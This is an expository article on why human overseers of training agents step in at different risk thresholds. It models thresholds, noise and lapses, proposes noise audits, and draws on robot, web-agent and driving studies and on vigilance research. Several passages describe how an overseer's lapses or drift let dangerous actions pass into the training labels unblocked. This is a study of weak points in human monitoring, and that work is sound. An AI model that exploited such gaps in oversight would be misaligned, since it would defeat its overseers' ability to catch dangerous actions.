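# Inconsistent intervention thresholds among human overseers during agent training

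## Human intervention during training and the threshold for stepping in

Human intervention during training is a safety method in which a person, the overseer, watches a program or robot (the agent) learn a task by doing it, and blocks its action or takes over the controls when its behaviour looks dangerous. The overseer's threshold is the level of perceived risk above which they step in. Thresholds differ between people, and one person's threshold can change during a shift. An agent that trains under several overseers, or a classifier that copies them, learns its safety limit from all their decisions combined.

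Agents of this kind learn mostly in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into what it does) to maximize the total reward over an episode. It finds good actions by trying many, without being shown the right one. In imitation learning, a person performs the task first, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's actions in the same situations. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a robotics company's account of its own training method, describes the weakness of pure imitation. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger one.

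There is a reason to keep a person nearby whether an agent learns by trial and error or by imitation. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent learning by trial and error, without a predictive model of its world, avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. This does no harm in a computer game, but on a real robot arm it can cause unstable contacts, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *OHP-RL*). In imitation learning, a person who takes over when the robot gets into trouble improves the training data by demonstrating how to recover from exactly the situations the robot gets itself into.

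### The scheme of Saunders and colleagues

The 2017 scheme puts the overseer between the agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the game and proposes an action. The overseer sees both before the action reaches the environment. If the action is acceptable, it goes through and the agent collects its normal reward. If the overseer judges it catastrophic, a safe action replaces it and a penalty replaces the reward. The safe action in Pong was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move with the shot removed.

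Meanwhile, the software stores every pair of state and proposed action with a label recording whether the human blocked the action. After some hours, the researchers pause the game and use these labels to train the Blocker, a classifier that takes over the blocking from the human. Here it is a neural network for images. It gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a cut-off. Saunders and colleagues wanted almost no missed catastrophes and accepted false alarms to achieve this. They suggest starting with a very low cut-off, at which the Blocker blocks far too many actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Once the Blocker does well on labels held back from its training, it replaces the human permanently and the game runs at full speed.

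Blocking has to continue because a penalty alone did not make the agents safe. In a comparison condition, agents received the penalty for catastrophes but nobody blocked their catastrophic actions, and the catastrophe rate levelled off above zero in all three games tested. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action kept swinging between about one in a billion and 0.3.

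The results with blocking were mixed. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team defined some: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, an agent had more than ten thousand of these in each game. With oversight, it had none in Pong and Space Invaders, and its death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

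The overseers were William Saunders and Girish Sastry, who co-wrote the paper and watched for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The conditions strongly favoured agreement, because they had helped write the rules they enforced and had picked only catastrophes that a last-moment change of course can avert, which an overseer can recognise without being skilled at the game. Even so, the Road Runner labels contained mistakes that mattered. Outside such a set-up, overseers have no written rule to fall back on, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately leave "catastrophic" undefined and let it mean whatever the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. That definition is workable with one overseer, but it gives no common standard to two who disagree.

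There would usually be more than one overseer because the work takes so many hours. The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe, multiplied by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The 166 is low because a new agent blunders constantly. For an agent that has already learned to avoid the danger, the number of observations per catastrophe rises to about 100,000, and the same simple Blocker would take 110 days of continuous watching. One person can't do that, so overseers would have to work in shifts, but the labels in the data set record only whether someone blocked the action, not who did.

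The Blocker can also remain in use after human oversight ends. In Pong, it blocked every catastrophe when used with agents other than the one it had learned from, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for seeking out the catastrophe. This is an advantage of the design, but it also means that the intervention threshold in the original labels applies to every later agent that runs behind the same Blocker.

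### Interventions in robot training today

Robot researchers in 2025 and 2026 use interventions as much to speed up learning as to prevent damage, and they turn them into training signals in different ways. The simplest is to imitate the correction. At Physical Intelligence, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot errs, and the recording serves as a new demonstration. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train the agent to value the human's action at +1 and the robot action that the human overrode at −1. With no other reward, two mobile robots learned their tasks within 15 minutes. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises three older methods that still serve as reference points. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover starts, Sirius weights recorded data according to the takeovers, and HIL-SERL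 adds the corrections to the stored experiences from which the agent keeps learning. HIL-SERL requires a lot of human effort, with a human intervention rate that averaged 54% across the five manipulation tasks in *UniIntervene++*. Unlike RLIF, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small bonus to the human's corrections to guide exploration. It does not train the agent to copy them, because in its data a correcting action implied about three times as many steps to the goal as the best available action. *ROVE* (2026) also treats takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality, and *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hands most of the interventions to a learned model similar to the Blocker.

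All of these methods depend on when the person intervenes. Physical Intelligence concedes that corrections are only as good as a person's ability to pick the right time to step in. An overseer who doesn't intervene is also labelling the data. Peng and colleagues treat robot actions that the human allows as compatible with what the human wants, and *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) assumes that a decision not to intervene marks the robot's action as good enough.

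### The threshold as a curve

Suppose that a fixed yardstick, independent of any overseer, gives each situation a risk score r from 0 to 1. An overseer with threshold τ and noise σ steps in with probability

P(step in at risk r) = Φ((r − τ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution lying below a given point. It equals 0.5 at zero, 0.84 at one and 0.16 at minus one. The formula follows from a simple picture of the decision. The overseer perceives the true risk plus a random error, the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the overseer acts whenever the perceived risk exceeds τ.

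In robot training, the closest published model of this threshold is the probit model in *MILE*. Korkmaz and Bıyık put the probability of a takeover at Φ(advantage − c), where the advantage is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. In their example, a robot arm is moving fast towards a jar at the edge of a countertop, and a person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. When ten people supervised a real arm that had to fit a block through a hole, they intervened around 30 to 40% of the time, and the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network did. But the researchers set c for each task and use the same value for every user, so the model does not account for differences between people.

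The formula also simplifies by considering only the risk at the present moment, whereas people seem to watch for longer than that. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated arm in three tasks. Takeovers came after a stretch without progress, while the quality of the robot's single action hardly distinguished them from other moments. A model based on stalled progress detected 61% of the interventions in held-out data, against 45% for a model based on action quality. It also raised many false alarms, since people stepped in at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. Because a simulated arm cannot hurt anyone, these participants were reacting to stalling with very little danger present, and the study does not show that people guarding against accidents wait in the same way. The curve can still partly account for the longer period people watch if the yardstick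 computes r over the last few seconds. These researchers, too, fitted one set of parameters to all participants.

Three separate properties govern how an overseer behaves, and each has its own number.

The threshold τ sets the position of the curve. An overseer with τ = 0.5 steps in half the time when the risk is 0.5, more often when it is higher and less often when it is lower. Thresholds can differ between overseers without anyone being in error, because τ may reflect how bad they think an accident would be or how tiresome they find taking over.

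Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells dangerous situations from safe ones, regardless of where the threshold lies. A smaller σ means higher sensitivity and a steeper curve. With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the chance of an intervention rises from 16% at risk 0.4 to 84% at risk 0.6. With σ = 0.2, it rises only from 31% to 69% over the same range.

A lapse is a failure to react for reasons unrelated to the risk, for example because the overseer looked away from the screen. If λ is the share of moments lost this way, the probability of intervening becomes (1 − λ)Φ((r − τ)/σ), which levels off at 1 − λ as the risk rises. An overseer with λ = 0.05 misses one emergency in twenty even when the danger is obvious.

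Noise in judging risk (σ) and lapses of attention (λ) can produce the same miss. Suppose two overseers both have a threshold of τ = 0.5 and face a situation at risk 0.7. One with σ = 0.4 and no lapses steps in 69% of the time, and one with σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 steps in 68% of the time. That situation alone wouldn't distinguish them, but other risk levels would. At risk 0.2, the first still intervenes in 23% of cases and the second almost never does. At risk 1.0, the first reaches 89% and the second stays at 70%. Advising either overseer to be more cautious would not address the problem, because the first needs a better view of the danger and the second needs a break or an alarm.

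### Three overseers and one episode

Suppose three overseers, A, B and C, take turns with the same agent and have thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. All three have the same noise, σ = 0.1, and no lapses, so they differ only in their thresholds. The chance that each steps in is as follows.

| Risk score | A (τ = 0.3) | B (τ = 0.5) | C (τ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 16% | under 1% |
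| 0.6 | over 99% | 84% | 2% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% |

The overseers mostly agree when the risk is 0.2 or 0.9, but they often disagree in between. Suppose the arm swings towards the glass jar and the risk is 0.6 on the yardstick. If A is on duty, A blocks the move, the state-action pair enters the data set as catastrophic, and the agent receives a penalty. If C is on duty, C allows the same move from the same position, the pair enters the data set as safe, and the agent keeps its normal reward. If B is on duty, the label is usually "catastrophic", but about one time in six it is "safe".

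A and C disagree about how much risk to allow, though both pay attention and see the risk equally well. A Blocker trained on their shifts receives the same picture with opposite labels and no indication that the labels came from different people. It could end up near A's limit, near C's, or at a level between them that none of the three overseers would defend, so it is unclear whose limit the agent would learn.

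## How much overseers differ from one another

Overseers A, B and C are invented, with thresholds far enough apart to make the problem easy to see. The differences between real overseers have to be measured, and counting the moves that two of them label differently isn't enough, because a disagreement can have different causes. One overseer may be stricter in general, or stricter only about that kind of move, or might have labeled the same move differently an hour later.

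### Level, pattern and occasion

The vocabulary for this kind of disagreement comes from *Noise* (2021) by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, a book about professionals who give different answers to the same question. It divides the variation into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. *How noisy is your company*, a review in strategy+business, gives an example of each. In level noise, some judges are more severe than others across bank robberies in general. In pattern noise, insurance underwriters recommend different prices for one specific policy. In occasion noise, a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

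The split carries over to thresholds. Let τ be the threshold that overseer i applies to a situation of kind j on occasion k. Then

τ(i, j, k) = μ + L(i) + P(i, j) + O(i, j, k)

where μ is the average threshold of the whole group and L is how far the overseer's own average lies above or below it. P is the extra leniency or strictness that this overseer applies to one kind of situation, and O is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

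The difference between A and C so far is level noise, since C tolerates more risk than A in every situation. A and B would show pattern noise if A were stricter about an arm that moves fast than about one that presses hard on a surface, and B were stricter about the arm that presses hard. Someone who compared only A's and B's averages would miss this difference.

Occasion noise includes the moment-to-moment noise σ and slower changes, such as drift from tiredness over a shift. An overseer who misjudges the risk by 0.05 acts like one who sees it correctly but has a threshold 0.05 higher or lower at that moment, so no one can distinguish the two from their decisions alone.

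Together, these differences can be large. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is noise from the raters. The figure does not transfer to overseers, who judge something more concrete, such as whether an arm is about to hit a jar, but it is a reason not to assume that their disagreement is small.

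### A noise audit with anchor clips

Kahneman and his co-authors recommend that organisations run a noise audit. In the audit, several professionals diagnose the same problem, and the variation in their conclusions is the noise, according to getAbstract's *You've Got a "Noise" Problem and You Don't Even Know It*.

Overseers can be compared by having them all watch the same recorded episodes, called anchor clips. Each overseer presses a button when they would step in, and the risk score at that moment is their onset risk. Some clips are repeated later in the session and again on another day, mixed with new ones so that overseers don't answer from memory. Differences between overseers on the same clip show level and pattern noise, and differences between one overseer's answers to a repeated clip show occasion noise.

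Live shifts are a poor substitute for clips because, if A stops the agent at a risk of 0.3, the episode never reaches the risk at which C would have acted. The clips have to come from runs in which nobody intervened, so dangerous situations have to be simulated. Reaction time also delays the button press, which makes slow overseers look more lenient than they are. If the risk climbs by 0.2 a second and a person takes half a second to react, their onset risk overstates their threshold by 0.1. Stopping each clip at a fixed risk and asking whether the overseer would intervene can avoid this.

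The online questionnaire behind *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) comes close to such a set of clips. Its 105 driving events vary a few quantities in steps. In the hard-braking events, for example, the starting gap was 5, 15 or 25 metres, the speed 80, 100 or 120 km/h, and the braking 2, 5 or 8 m/s². A similar grid for a robot arm would cover the middle range of risk, where overseers disagree most. But the questionnaire measured how risky an event feels, and two people who feel the same risk may still differ on whether to take over.

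With the results in hand, the arithmetic is short. The thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.533. They lie 0.233 below, 0.033 below and 0.267 above it, and the average of the squared distances (the variance) is 0.042. If each overseer has within-overseer noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, that adds a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. The share of the total variance that lies between people is then

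0.042 / (0.042 + 0.0025) ≈ 94%

If the noise is 0.2, it adds 0.04 to the total, and the share drops to 0.042 / 0.082, or about 51%. With the noise of 0.1 from the earlier example, the share is 81%.

The remedy depends on this share. At 94%, a record of who was on duty would explain nearly all the variation. At 51%, about half would remain even if one person worked every shift. Both figures assume that A, B and C are the entire staff. If the three were a sample from a larger pool, the usual correction (dividing the sum of squared distances by two instead of three) would raise the shares to 96% and 61%, though three people are far too few to estimate the spread of a pool.

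Noise also determines how many clips an audit needs. Suppose again that the noise is 0.2, and that A's and B's thresholds are only 0.2 apart. If each judges one clip, the difference between their judgments has a standard deviation of 0.28, so a single clip is weak evidence of who is stricter. If each judges 16 clips, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.07, and the gap is clear.

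To see pattern noise in the numbers, suppose the audit contains clips of fast movements and clips of hard contacts, and the thresholds turn out like this:

| Kind of clip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast movement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hard contact | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The averages and the level variance of 0.042 are the same as before, but A and B now agree about hard contacts and are 0.4 apart on fast movements. A and B each depart from their own average by 0.1 and C does not depart at all, which gives a pattern variance of 0.0067. With noise of 0.05, level accounts for 82% of the total variance, pattern for 13% and occasion for 5%. Without the repeated clips, an auditor could not tell whether the 18% left over after level arose because A and B held different views about fast movements or because their judgments varied from one occasion to the next.

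The audit must also record overseers' names, because without them three consistent overseers with different thresholds look much like one inconsistent overseer. If A, B and C each have noise of 0.1 and work equal shifts, together they step in 5% of the time at risk 0.2, 33% at 0.4, 62% at 0.6 and 95% at 0.9. A single overseer with a threshold of 0.53 and noise of 0.23 would step in 7%, 28%, 61% and 95% of the time at the same risk levels.

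### Four styles among users of a web agent

Saunders and colleagues, Korkmaz and Bıyık, and Teegavarapu and colleagues all had more than one person supervise, but none of them reported each person's intervention threshold. The closest studies involve web agents and cars that were already in use, so they do not compare thresholds among the overseers of one training run either.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people supervising a web-browsing agent. Each person did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten more of their own choice, for a total of 400 runs. The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. A browser extension highlighted each action the agent proposed, and the user could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over.

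The researchers computed four numbers for each person. Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions, and intensity is the number of human steps per agent step. Position is how far into the run the human steps came on average. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent regained control. The researchers then grouped people with similar numbers into four styles using k-means, a clustering method in which the number of groups is chosen in advance.

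Hands-on users stepped in often and did much of the work, alternating with the agent. Collaborative users intervened selectively, stepped in earlier and consistently handed control back. Takeover users rarely stepped in, did so late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-off users never intervened, so the researchers left them out when they trained a predictor of interventions for each of the other styles.

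The shared tasks make this a better comparison than most, and the finding that people differ in how they supervise is believable. But it is weak evidence about thresholds, because how often someone intervenes depends on what the agent does as well as on the person. The same 20 people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a shared task but only 0.9 of 7.0 in a task they chose themselves, and nothing suggests that choosing the task made them more tolerant of risk. Even on shared tasks, the agent may have made different mistakes for different people, because it was a language model working on live websites. Participants could also try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. Even the basic rate of intervention is uncertain, since the paper's totals (1,476 human steps out of 4,224) imply more than twice the human share that these averages do.

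Many of the interventions had nothing to do with danger. Users took over when the agent was stuck in a loop, when it met a captcha or an awkward drop-down menu, or when they realised they had not told it which brand of toothpaste to buy. Some users stopped the agent before it made a mistake they could not undo. This is the kind of intervention that matters for a safety limit, but the four numbers combine it with the rest. Two of them, intensity and the handback rate, mostly describe what people did after stepping in.

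Intervention counts alone can't show why overseers in the Hands-off group rarely intervene. Suppose C, with a threshold of 0.8, watches an agent whose risk never rises above 0.5. C will almost never intervene, and neither will an overseer who isn't paying attention. Only their responses to higher-risk clips would distinguish the two.

The evidence for the four styles is thin. They come from 20 people, an average of five per group, and the boundaries could easily move with another 20. K-means also produces as many groups as the researcher specifies, whether or not people fall into natural types. In the data for the predictors, Takeover users intervened at 11 of 131 steps (8%) and Hands-on users at 37 of 296 (13%), a smaller difference than you would expect from the names.

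### When drivers take over from automation

Driving provides many more takeovers to study, and distance and speed give a measure of the situation that does not depend on the driver. But much of the research measures how fast people respond to a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The studies differed in their tasks, warnings and degrees of urgency, so this range does not measure how much people differ. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a single simulator experiment with 30 participants, found a mean of 3.12 seconds with a standard deviation of only 0.62. Neither result measures thresholds, because a driver responding to a request does not have to decide whether the risk is high enough to take over.

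In a voluntary takeover, the driver decides whether to intervene. For *Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017), 23 BMW employees drove 35.5 km of motorway near Munich at peak hours with adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car in front. Drivers could switch it off, or override it briefly by pressing the accelerator. In the stretches analysed, which exclude lane changes, they switched it off between zero and seven times each, with a mean of 2.39 and a standard deviation of 1.83. They overrode it between zero and 26 times each, with a mean of 4.61 and a standard deviation of 5.88.

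Part of this spread is chance. If all 23 drivers had been equally likely to switch the system off, and had done so at random moments, their counts would still have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 (the square root of the mean). The observed 1.83 is barely larger. For overriding, chance alone would give about 2.1, far below the observed 5.88, so those differences between drivers are real. But people press the accelerator because the car is too slow for them, so the override count is the weakest measure of how much danger they accept.

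A statistical model that allowed for speed, gap, road layout and other cars gave a fairer comparison. It included a term for each driver's general tendency to take control, with a standard deviation of 0.857 on the model's scale. In the same traffic, a driver one standard deviation above the average had about 2.4 times the average driver's odds of taking control in a given second, and about 5.5 times the odds of a driver one standard deviation below. Some drivers seem to be readier to take control for any reason, which isn't quite the same as being stricter. A driver who merely tolerated less risk would switch the system off more and override it less, but the drivers who switched it off more often also overrode it more often (the correlation between the two tendencies was 0.91).

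Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2017) also tried to estimate the threshold directly, in a set of workshop slides titled *Modelling Choices of Control Transitions and Speed Regulations*. They assumed that a driver leaves the system alone while the felt risk stays between a lowest and a highest acceptable level. The highest acceptable level had a mean of 2.07 on the model's scale and a standard deviation of 0.253 between drivers. Drivers with moderate experience of the system and drivers with a more patient driving style accepted less risk than others.

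The slides do not list the size of the noise, which is needed to judge whether 0.253 is large. Models of this type usually set the noise to 1. If this one does, the leftover differences between drivers account for 0.064 / 1.064, or about 6% of the variance, far below the 51% and 94% for the invented overseers. The estimate is preliminary, and it probably understates how much drivers differ, because the noise also includes everything about the traffic that the model omitted. *Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*, the journal article that followed in 2018, keeps limits that vary between drivers and within one driver over time. It comes closest in this literature to separating level from occasion, although no two drivers faced the same situation and each drove the route only once.

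*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a larger dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It measures looming, the speed at which the car closes on the one ahead divided by the remaining gap, and compares the looming that the automation allowed with what a model of average human braking would have produced. For every 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. This is a risk curve much like Φ((r − τ)/σ), but Wang and Zhou fitted a single curve for all drivers. With an average of 45 takeovers per driver, it should be possible to fit separate curves for many of them.

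Such an analysis would first have to sort the takeovers by reason. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) lists reasons such as situations the system was not built for, wrong decisions caused by faulty sensor data, and personal preference about how the car should drive. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 reviewed events, or about 17 per driver. A driver who took over because they prefer a longer gap to the car ahead would remain in that sample and appear cautious.

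### Why one overseer is stricter than another

Part of the difference may be a sensible response to different costs. Suppose the risk score r is the probability of an accident if nobody acts, and that stepping in always prevents it. Let M be the cost of an accident and F the cost of a false alarm, such as a lost training episode. Waiting has an expected cost of r × M, and stepping in has an expected cost of (1 − r) × F. The overseer should step in when r is above

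τ = F / (F + M)

B's threshold of 0.5 then means that a false alarm is as bad as an accident. A's 0.3 means that a false alarm is a little under half as bad, and C's 0.8 that it is four times as bad. C's threshold is hard to defend on a robot that can break things, but it would make sense in a simulator, where an accident requires only a reset. An overseer who moved from one to the other might keep the old threshold. Neither Huq and colleagues nor the driving researchers varied how bad a false alarm was while holding the risk constant, so how strongly this affects real thresholds is still unknown.

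An overseer's skill at recovery can raise or lower their threshold. If a rescue succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes F / (F + s × M). When F = M and s = 0.5, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because taking over is less useful when the rescue may fail. But a less skilled overseer also needs more time for the rescue and so has reason to start early, while an expert can wait longer.

The driving studies confirm that recovery skill varies, but they don't show which effect is stronger. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main predictor of a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people and found fewer slow, unsafe takeovers among those who had practised handing over control before.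 Both studies concern what happens once a takeover is under way. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* addresses willingness to take over, and reports that drivers' confidence about doing so at a heightened risk increases with age. However, it measures stated intentions, and drivers' confidence may not reflect their skill.

Differences in instructions between studies probably explain some of the spread. Varotto and colleagues told their drivers to use the system as they thought appropriate, so personal preferences could affect the results, while Saunders and Sastry enforced rules that they had helped to write. Overseers who are free to use their own judgment are therefore likely to differ more than overseers who share a rule, and the motorway figures probably overstate the disagreement to expect in a training run with written rules.

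Finally, two overseers may have different views of the same scene. If B's camera makes the gap to the jar look larger than it is, and B therefore underestimates the risk by 0.2, B's threshold of 0.5 will look like 0.7 on the yardstick. In the simulator experiment with 30 drivers, visibility had no significant effect on reaction time, but those drivers were responding to a request to take over and did not have to spot the danger themselves. An audit can test for this effect by having everyone judge the clips first from one shared camera and then from their own usual view. Any gap that appears only in the second round comes from the view, and a better camera would reduce it more than a discussion of how cautious to be.

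## Fatigue, workload and lapses within a shift

An overseer can supervise differently in the first and last hours of a shift, even with the same camera and the same consequences to weigh. Psychologists have studied this change mostly as the vigilance decrement, in which a person detects a smaller share of rare signals as a long watch goes on. Their evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests in which people watch a screen or listen for tones, so applying it to overseers is an inference.

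### From Mackworth's clock to three explanations

Norman Mackworth began this research during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing more signals the longer they watched. In his clock test, people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of work since then. It describes the decline Mackworth found as robust after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. In two of the three laboratory curves it reproduces, the detection rate falls from around 70% to just above 50% within two hours.

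Three articles from 1963 explained the decline differently. Broadbent and Gregory thought that people became more reluctant to report a doubtful signal. J. Mackworth and Taylor thought that people became worse at telling signals from background. Jerison and Pickett suspected that people sometimes stopped attending to the display. Psychologists describe the growing reluctance as a "stricter" or "conservative" criterion. These terms can be confusing because an overseer who is more reluctant to report danger has a higher threshold and is therefore more lenient.

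The dispute continued for decades. Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies in 1977 and found that the threshold rose consistently, while sensitivity fell only in some studies, by around 20%. See and colleagues combined 42 studies in 1995 and found lower sensitivity in the vast majority of the 138 conditions tested. Klein and Feltmate question the second result because many of these tests produce very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same complaint in *Beyond detection rate*. Klein and Feltmate also point out that a person who looks away produces neither detections nor false alarms, which is easy to mistake for a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

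### Separating the three changes

Overseer B starts the shift with a threshold (τ) of 0.5, noise (σ) of 0.1 and no lapses (λ = 0). To show how the explanations differ, the table gives values of the curve (1 − λ)Φ((r − τ)/σ) at the end of the shift, changing one of these numbers at a time.

| Risk score | Start of shift | Threshold τ rises to 0.6 | Noise σ rises to 0.2 | Lapse rate λ rises to 0.1 |
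|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | under 1% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 2% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

B intervenes less often at a risk of 0.6 whichever number has changed, so someone who counted missed dangers only at that level would call all three cases fatigue. With λ = 0.1, B fails to respond to even extreme danger one time in ten, which no shift of the threshold can reproduce. For leniency alone to make B miss a risk of 0.9 that often, the threshold would have to rise to 0.77, and B would intervene at a risk of 0.6 only 4% of the time instead of 76%.

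Lapses are also easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher tests B, who sometimes lapses, only at risks of 0.4 and 0.6, and assumes that B is always paying attention. From intervention rates of 14% and 76%, the researcher would estimate a threshold of 0.52 and noise of 0.11, and would conclude that B is slightly tired but dependable. An attentive overseer with that threshold and noise would miss a risk of 0.9 less than once in 2,000 times, but B misses it one time in ten.

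To tell the changes apart, a researcher needs the whole curve, measured with signals that range from barely visible to obvious. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted such curves to data from 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual detection task. Each block lasted four minutes, according to the conference abstract, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*. The curve's position, slope and upper limit all changed, which is evidence of a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more lapses, respectively.

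Later studies confirmed two of the changes, the higher threshold and the increase in lapses. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a higher threshold, and only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, 2023) is the fuller publication. It covers two online experiments with 102 and 192 people and probably includes some of the same data. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) reanalysed a different task with 553 people and also attributed the changes in performance to threshold and lapses. A preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not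 Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), reached the same conclusion. Some of these studies share authors, but together they provide good evidence for a rising threshold and more lapses, and only weak evidence for falling sensitivity.

The guess rate in Gyles's title is the chance that a distracted person presses the key anyway. It matters in a laboratory, where participants have to respond to a steady stream of trials. A distracted overseer of a robot does nothing, so the formula above doesn't need a guess rate.

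In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley judge from this literature that the rising threshold accounts for most of the fall in detections. That must depend partly on how strong the test signals are. A higher threshold makes people miss weak signals, so it will account for most of the fall wherever most signals are weak. An overseer guarding against accidents cares more about strong signals, which people miss mainly because of lapses.

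### How each change alters the training labels

If B's threshold drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 over a shift, B blocks an action at risk 0.55 about 69% of the time at the start and 31% at the end. Any action B allows enters the data set labeled as safe. The drift changes the labels for moderate risks, but the worst dangers still get the right label. A Blocker trained on the late labels would learn a looser but still orderly limit.

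When B's sensitivity drops, B starts to block some harmless moves, for which the agent loses reward, and lets through more actions that B would have stopped when fresh. Most of these mistakes involve risks close to the threshold, where even an alert overseer's labels are uncertain.

During a lapse, an overseer labels even an obvious danger as acceptable. If B is looking at a phone, an arm swinging at full speed towards the glass jar gets the same label as an arm standing still, and the agent receives its normal reward for the swing. The Pong Blocker needed about 120 catastrophes as examples. With λ = 0.1, the agent would have to attempt about 133 to produce 120 blocks, and the other 13 would enter the data set as safe. These errors would also be clustered. If the agent acts ten times a second and B looks away for two seconds, B mislabels twenty actions in a row, all from the same approach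 to the jar.

Researchers can correct some of these labels afterwards. If the jar breaks, they can find the moment in the recording and change the label. But if the arm misses the jar by luck, nothing draws attention to the episode.

Slower reactions cause a smaller error of the same kind. Klein and Feltmate cite an early experiment in which reaction times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. Since a late reaction raises the onset risk, an audit based on onset risk alone would record this slowing as drift. Sleep loss also slows people, and can do so from the start of a shift. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person responds as fast as possible when a timer appears, and the usual score is the number of responses that take half a second or more. Losing around four hours of sleep has a moderate to large effect on this score, even in three-minute tests.

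### When the decrement shrinks

How much performance declines during a real shift depends on how the work is organised. Mackworth reduced or eliminated the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both problems. The decline is therefore probably smaller among overseers who take regular breaks than in experiments with unbroken watches.

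Motivation may also matter. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, describes the view that the rising threshold is largely strategic, because people become less willing to spend effort and adopt a more conservative criterion. If so, the right incentives could keep an overseer's threshold steady. A reminder to pay attention probably won't be enough, since Mackworth's exhortations failed.

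Tiredness should also affect labels for fast movements more than labels for slow ones. Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* that detections do not decline when the signal stays in place until someone notices it. An overseer who looks away has time to look back and catch an arm pressing too hard on a table, but not one swinging past a jar.

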